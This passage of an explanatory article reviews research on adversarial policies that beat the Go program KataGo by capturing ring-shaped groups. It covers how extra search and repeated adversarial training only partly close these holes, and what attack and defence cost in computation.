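| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
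| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search improves KataGo's judgement. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in 8 of the 10 positions and in 5 of the 6 short traps. The first row is zero because Pelrine selected positions that KataGo had got wrong. Some of the early gains could also come from the randomness of the search. In one position, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one at 100,000. The overall trend is still clear in both sets.

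The short traps also show that correcting even a shallow mistake can take a great deal of search. A human who counted the ring's liberties would need to look only three moves ahead. KataGo failed in all six positions with 5,000 visits, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human. In the hardest of the six, it still chose a losing move after a million visits and found the right one at 2.5 million. We would expect this from the formula for dividing visits if the policy head gives the capturing moves very low priors.

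Wang and colleagues consider 500,000 visits feasible in practice. At their benchmark's speed, that would take several minutes per move. But the positions came from an older adversary trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary beat KataGo in 82 per cent of games when KataGo used twice as many visits as the largest search in the table, so its traps must be harder to detect.

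### The adversary learns to set deeper traps

Wang and colleagues measured how many moves ahead KataGo would have had to look. They randomly chose 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 by the finished adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, Pelrine found KataGo's last chance to win and counted the moves from there to the capture of the ring.

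The count assumes the fastest possible capture, because in the games KataGo sometimes resigned first or the adversary captured later than it could have. It includes delaying moves only if KataGo played them. Including every possible delaying move would have inflated the count with moves that KataGo's search easily dismissed, while excluding them all would have ignored moves that had misled it. The researchers also replaced one game that had an unusually complicated triple ko.

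| | Older adversary, KataGo at 1,600 visits | Finished adversary, KataGo at 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves to capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Games with a three-move trap | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The difference between the means is statistically significant (p = 0.014), and none of the traps against the ten-million-visit KataGo was shorter than five moves. Pelrine also judged these positions to be more complex, with more plausible moves for the search to consider. Two extra moves can mean that the search needs 40 times as many visits to reach the capture, if only one visit in 20 follows the opponent's extra move and one in two follows KataGo's reply.

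Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary learned to prefer deeper traps when it trained against victims that searched more. The way its play developed supports this. Its early wins against KataGo with 4,096 visits seem to have required traps at least three moves deep, but many of its traps at that stage were shallower.

Some of the difference could also come from selection, because a KataGo that searches more escapes from shallow traps and the comparison includes only the games it lost. Wang and colleagues think this effect can't be large, since the adversary won about three quarters of its games at ten million visits. But if KataGo had escaped from all six three-move traps in the older sample, it would have won 24 per cent of those games, close to its actual win rate at ten million visits. The mean for the remaining 19 games would have been 7.42 moves, so selection alone could account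 for about half of the two-move difference.

### A billion visits

The hardest test used positions from five randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost to the adversary while searching with a million visits per move. Pelrine again identified KataGo's last chance to win in each game, and KataGo searched that position with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

Wang and colleagues note that this is around a hundred times more search than programs use in tournaments against each other. At the speed of their benchmark, one move would take more than four days. They conclude that more search alone is unlikely to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

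KataGo had already failed in all five positions with a million visits, so they are not typical of all ring positions. Each is also its last chance to save the ring. In a real game it could have done so earlier, when the right move might have been easier to find. Even so, five failures out of five imply, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that a billion visits would fail in at least 48 per cent of positions selected this way.

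A failure on this scale is surprising, but it fits the way the search divides its visits. In the simplified calculation for an eight-move refutation, lowering the prior of each of the opponent's moves from 5 to 1 per cent raises the visits needed from 2.6 million to 1.6 billion.

### Attacks that a little search defeats

The pass attack is much easier to stop. Its win rate falls to 15 per cent when KataGo uses 8 visits and to zero at 32. Giving the adversary more visits did not help it against KataGo with 8 visits.

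Even less search is enough to defend against the simple attackers that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. None worked well once KataGo had 4 visits, and even Network 127, which had lost every game to random moves, became much harder to exploit with that much search.

In these attacks KataGo passes too early. If the opponent also passes, the game ends, so the actual result is only two moves below the root of the search tree. The opponent's pass probably also has a high prior, since passing is the normal reply when a game seems finished. A ring that the adversary can capture in three moves is almost as close to the root, but the policy head gives low priors to the moves that lead to the capture. How much search it takes to correct an error therefore depends on the priors of the moves that reveal it as well as on how many there are.

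The gift attack lies between the pass attack and the cyclic attack in how much extra search helps against it. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider that version of KataGo superhuman, but its win rate falls at higher visit counts. In the sample game, the adversary had its second eye three moves after the gift. Its stones were then an ordinary living group, which the value head should judge correctly, so the search has to look only a few moves past the gift to find the mistake.

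The adversary's training was also sensitive to small increases in KataGo's search. When Tseng and colleagues raised KataGo's budget directly from 4 to 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell sharply and it made little progress, so they went up one visit at a time. Later they moved from 128 to 256 visits too soon, and the win rate collapsed again. It recovered only after they went back to 128.

*Positional adversarial training* suggests a possible reason why the gift attack becomes harder to carry out. KataGo offers the stones only if no other move on the board seems much more valuable. For the attack to work, KataGo must also spend so few visits on that part of the board that it misses what happens next. As search increases, the attacker has to balance the position more precisely, which would explain why Pelrine's attempts by hand failed at 256 and 512 visits.

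The gift attack may also be weak at high visits because of how this adversary trained. It never faced a KataGo with more than 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained several cyclic adversaries up to the same limit, and some remained effective at much higher visit counts while others weakened. They suspect that the starting network, the order of opponents and chance all influence which kind of attack an adversary finds. The gift adversary started from a version of the cyclic adversary that could beat KataGo only when KataGo did not search.

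### Extra stones on the board

In a different kind of attack, the attacker changes the position instead of playing a game. Lan and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), added one or two "meaningless" stones, which do not affect the outcome, to a Go board and looked for cases in which the program then chose a worse move. This resembles well-known attacks on image classifiers, in which tiny changes to a picture alter the classifier's answer.

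In one example, KataGo plays Black with 50 visits. On the original board, it chooses a move that secures a large territory. With two extra stones on the board, it switches to a move that saves four of its own stones but gives up the much larger gain.

According to Wang and colleagues, the added stones barely change KataGo's estimate of the winning chances at 800 visits. A modest amount of search is therefore enough for KataGo to treat the stones as unimportant in its overall evaluation. This suggests another shallow error, although it does not prove that KataGo would choose the right move with 800 visits.

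Wang and colleagues object that the attack is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as part of its input, and after the change those moves make it look as if KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could place stones for the opponent would also have much easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. The cyclic adversary has to reach its positions by legal play. The study of added stones is still useful evidence that the network's preferences can change for irrelevant reasons, but we can learn little from it about whether an opponent could exploit this in a game.

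### An attack on AlphaZero that survived search

The results for KataGo suggest that search easily fixes mistakes about the end of the game, but this may not be true of other agents. Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero with an adversary that also exploited how the network handled scoring at the end of a game. The adversary's win rate fell only from 90 per cent without search to 65 per cent at 800 visits.

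This victim program is not public, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength at 800 visits from published matches with other programs. A chain of results through GnuGo, a much weaker program, gives a rating of 3174, which would put the victim among the top 300 or so human players. A second chain, through Pachi, gives between 3419 and 3813, depending on how strong Pachi was. A third, through the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, makes the victim slightly stronger than Lee. The best human at the time had a rating of 3845. KataGo at ten million visits is far stronger than any of these estimates.

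A difference in training may explain why only one of the two attacks survived search. Wang and colleagues trained the pass adversary only against KataGo without search. Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary against opponents that searched with gradually increasing budgets. They report that it learned an effective exploit at every level of search they tried, but took significantly longer when AlphaZero searched more. The pass attack's failure at 32 visits therefore shows only that search defeats that adversary. An adversary trained against 32 visits might have found a way to delay when KataGo's search discovers the result.

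Search also increases the computation needed to find an attack, because the attacker has to run the victim's search in every training game. The cyclic adversary needed about 750 days of computation on a V100 processor to win 65 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and roughly 460 more days to reach 94 per cent. Training the pass adversary took 20 V100 days in total.

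## Does training on the exploits close the holes?

Extra search only slows the cyclic attack, so a lasting fix would have to make the network evaluate rings more accurately. The obvious way to do this is adversarial training, which trains the network on positions or games in which attackers exploited it.

Adversarial training also tests the explanations for the weakness. If KataGo misjudged rings only because self-play rarely produced them, it should learn to judge them correctly once it has trained on enough of them. If it also fails to generalise from one ring to another, it should beat the attacks it has trained on but still lose to new variants.

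### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's public training run in mid-December 2022. He chose them from the cyclic adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand. Some versions of a ring differed only in its number of liberties, while others differed in the number of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if the opponent can force its owner to fill it, because the stones around it are not all connected. In a ring, those stones may connect the long way round, which makes the eye real. With these contrasting versions in the data, the network cannot do well by treating every ring as safe or every ring as lost.

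KataGo then played ordinary self-play games from these positions. These games rose from 0.08 per cent of all games to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other kinds of vulnerable ring.

Over the next six months, the original cyclic adversary won fewer and fewer games against new KataGo networks. The strongest 60-block network of May 2023 had trained on ring positions for about the last eighth of its training. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that this network beat the adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The 2022 network had lost every such game. With search, the new network won all 50 games at 32 visits per move and all 400 in a larger test with more search, according to Wang and colleagues.

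### Each new network loses to a new adversary

Wang and colleagues then continued training the cyclic adversary, now against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 days of computation on a V100 processor, it won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

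Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks. By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year, but a new cyclic adversary still won 65 per cent of games against that month's strongest network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it, so the adversary learned a narrow strategy that worked reliably.

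In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and from the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits from 91 per cent to zero. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary that builds a larger, elongated ring, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

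The table compares the four cyclic adversaries. The training column gives only the computation added at that stage. The adversary for May 2023 started from the original one, and the last two both started from the adversary for May 2023.

| KataGo network | Adversary's added training (V100 days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ring training | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
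| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The rise in win rates from May 2023 onwards doesn't show that KataGo got worse at defending rings. The later adversaries had a head start, and Wang and colleagues stopped training theirs because of a conference deadline while it still seemed to be improving.

Training on rings seems to have closed some holes and left others open. If the network were instead forgetting how to defend one kind of ring while learning to defend another, each new adversary would exploit a hole that the latest training had opened. But the adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27 per cent won by the adversary trained specifically to beat that network. The older network already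 had this weakness, and its own adversary had not learned to exploit it. Wu likewise found that older KataGo networks misjudged positions from the gift attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers may have used too few ring games. Tseng and colleagues tried many more in a procedure called *iterated adversarial training*. They started with the 2022 network as the defender and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

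The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. In the games against the attacker, it learned only from its own moves, so self-play supplied about 90 per cent of its training data. The researchers chose this mixture after testing others. With 80 per cent self-play data or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 95 per cent or more it learned the defence slowly.

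With 256 visits per move, each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it was training on, but it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the attackers played poorly apart from their one exploit. With only 4 visits, the defenders remained vulnerable. The training seems to have only partly corrected the network's errors, with search compensating for some of the rest.

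The attackers kept capturing rings but changed how they set up the rings, especially the group inside. In the first round, the attacker used a small living group, and in the second a very large one. From the fourth to the sixth round, it first claimed an area, then let the defender invade and form the ring by cutting off a group at the edge. In the seventh and eighth rounds, it built the inside group around ko fights. The final attacker used a compact diamond of stones.

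These differences hardly matter to a human defender. Against any of these attacks, a person can easily capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring, because the inside group has few liberties. Tseng and colleagues judge programs by a standard they call *human robustness*. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and consistently win a game that the program would lose. They estimate that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time, so all the programs they tested fail.

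After nine rounds, the final attacker won 59 per cent of games against the final defender when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536, although the attacker had never trained against a defender using more than 512.

The researchers also trained two attackers that had no access to the intermediate defenders. One of them, the *atari* adversary, leaves many of its own stones where the defender could capture them on the next move. It gets the defender to form a ring held together partly by bamboo joints, then threatens to cut one of the joints. The defender connects the joint, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

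This adversary won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these experiments, concludes that the defender is easy to attack until it searches a lot. The other new attacker, which passes on its first few turns, had similar results, winning 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

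The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against the final defender, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Training against attackers may not explain the whole decline, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify their own.

### What attack and defence cost

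Tseng and colleagues measure a program's *training-compute robustness* by how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it. If $C(\alpha)$ is the computation needed to train adversary $\alpha$, the robustness of program $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha}\big\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\big\}$$

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the program. At $p = 0.5$, the adversary has to win half its games. A copy of the program can do that, so $R_{0.5}$ is never more than the computation that went into training the program itself. Nobody can try every possible adversary, so experiments give only upper bounds.

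The original cyclic adversary was trained with about 750 days of computation and won 65 per cent of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network itself took 21,681 days, more than Wang and colleagues had estimated, so the adversary used about 3.5 per cent as much computation. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 days, including the training of the adversaries it was developed from, which is about 9 per cent of that network's 41,511 days.

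The bound rose about fivefold when measured in days, and about two and a half times as a share of KataGo's training. The training an attack actually needs may have risen by less, since the researchers did not look for the shortest route. Anyone who already has the adversary for May 2023 needs only the last 293 days of training.

Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 days of computation and the defenders 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Each round of defence took between 8 and 85 days, and each round of attack between 238 and 1,195. The fourth attacker spent about 420 days training against an unfinished version of the defender, which the researchers later thought they could have skipped. Without those days, the ratio would still be about 17 to 1.

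This ratio understates the computation defence needs, because each defender only had to learn to stop one known attack. Each also needed a trained attacker to learn from, so the total should include the computation used to find attacks. An average attack took 568 days of computation. The computation that went into KataGo's May 2024 network would be enough for only about 73 such attacks.

The compute required also limited how well the procedure worked. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight trained against defenders using at most 32 visits, and did badly against those defenders at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think the defenders held up only because these attackers were weak, since the final attacker beat the same defenders even at high visit counts. Each time, the next defender had only a weak attack to learn from.

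Still, adversarial training does make some attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the retrained network than against the original, and they think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractically large. The atari adversary also won only 4 per cent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits after 1,401 days of training, and more training did not help much.

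The defender gained less protection at lower visit counts. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60 per cent of games after about 500 days, sooner than the original adversary had reached that rate against the undefended network. The atari adversary's lack of progress at 4,096 visits is weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary had seemed stuck for several hundred days before it suddenly improved. The final attacker from the nine rounds can still beat the defender when the defender uses far more search.

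### Why one ring doesn't teach the next

Wu thinks fights around rings vary too much for a few examples to cover. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments for a general audience, he calls the number of kinds "combinatorically large". The fights differ in the size of the ring, its eyes, the liberties, the state of the group inside, and how solidly the ring's stones are connected. The ring may also be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both, and kos can complicate the count.

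Even in a rough count, these possibilities multiply quickly. Three ring sizes, three kinds of eye (none, small or large), two kinds of connection, three conditions for the inside group (dead, alive or unsettled) and three possible aims for the ring make 162 combinations. If the ring, the inside group and an outside group can each have one of five liberty counts, there are 20,250. Many of these would be redundant for a network that generalised well, but a network that learned them one by one would need a very large range of examples.

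Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many remaining flaws, more or less by chance, and then exploit only those. This fits the experiments well, since known attacks soon stopped working but new adversaries found different rings, including some that older networks had already evaluated incorrectly.

The retrained networks had many ring positions to learn from. KataGo's training data grew by about 266 million positions between the last network before ring training and the May 2023 network. If 0.08 per cent of those came from ring games, that is about 200,000 positions. The defender in the nine rounds was trained on roughly six million positions from games against attackers, judging by how fast its training used up new data. Many of these positions came before a ring had formed. Even so, a human beginner needs only a short explanation to learn the defence.

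However, the six million positions came from only nine attackers, each of which tended to produce certain shapes. Many similar examples were not enough, but a more varied set might work better. The network seems to have learned corrections for particular kinds of ring, because if it had learned to count any ring's liberties correctly, it should have coped with many of the new variants too.

KataGo learned to defend against the second set of ring positions, added in February 2024, faster than against the first, which had taken several hundred million training steps. Some of what it learned from the first set may have carried over, although the new positions could also have been easier to learn from.

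Tseng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest two ways forward. The first is to find attacks with much less compute, so that the defender can train on far more of them. For example, *latent adversarial training* disturbs the network's internal activations directly, without training a complete attacker. The second is to develop training methods that generalise from fewer attacks. They also suggest updating the defender while an attacker is learning to exploit it, since every attack so far has been trained against a frozen network. Population methods such as PSRO, and the method behind DeepNash, have not yet been tested against the cyclic attack.

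### KataGo since May 2024

When Tseng and colleagues attacked the May 2024 network, a stronger one was already available. KataGo's developers had begun releasing a larger kind of network that month, but the researchers' modified version of the program would have needed extra work to run it. No published study appears to have trained an adversary against one of these larger networks, so it is unclear how vulnerable they are.

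KataGo's public training has continued. In April and May 2025, the training project announced a new format for training data and several additional networks, including one for very large boards. According to the 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5, which mostly list bug fixes, the program is still improving. KataGo now supports transformer networks, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to the cyclic attack, so changing the type of network is unlikely to close the hole by itself.

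Wu does not regard the problem as solved. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he still discusses circular groups among the positions that are difficult for Go programs.
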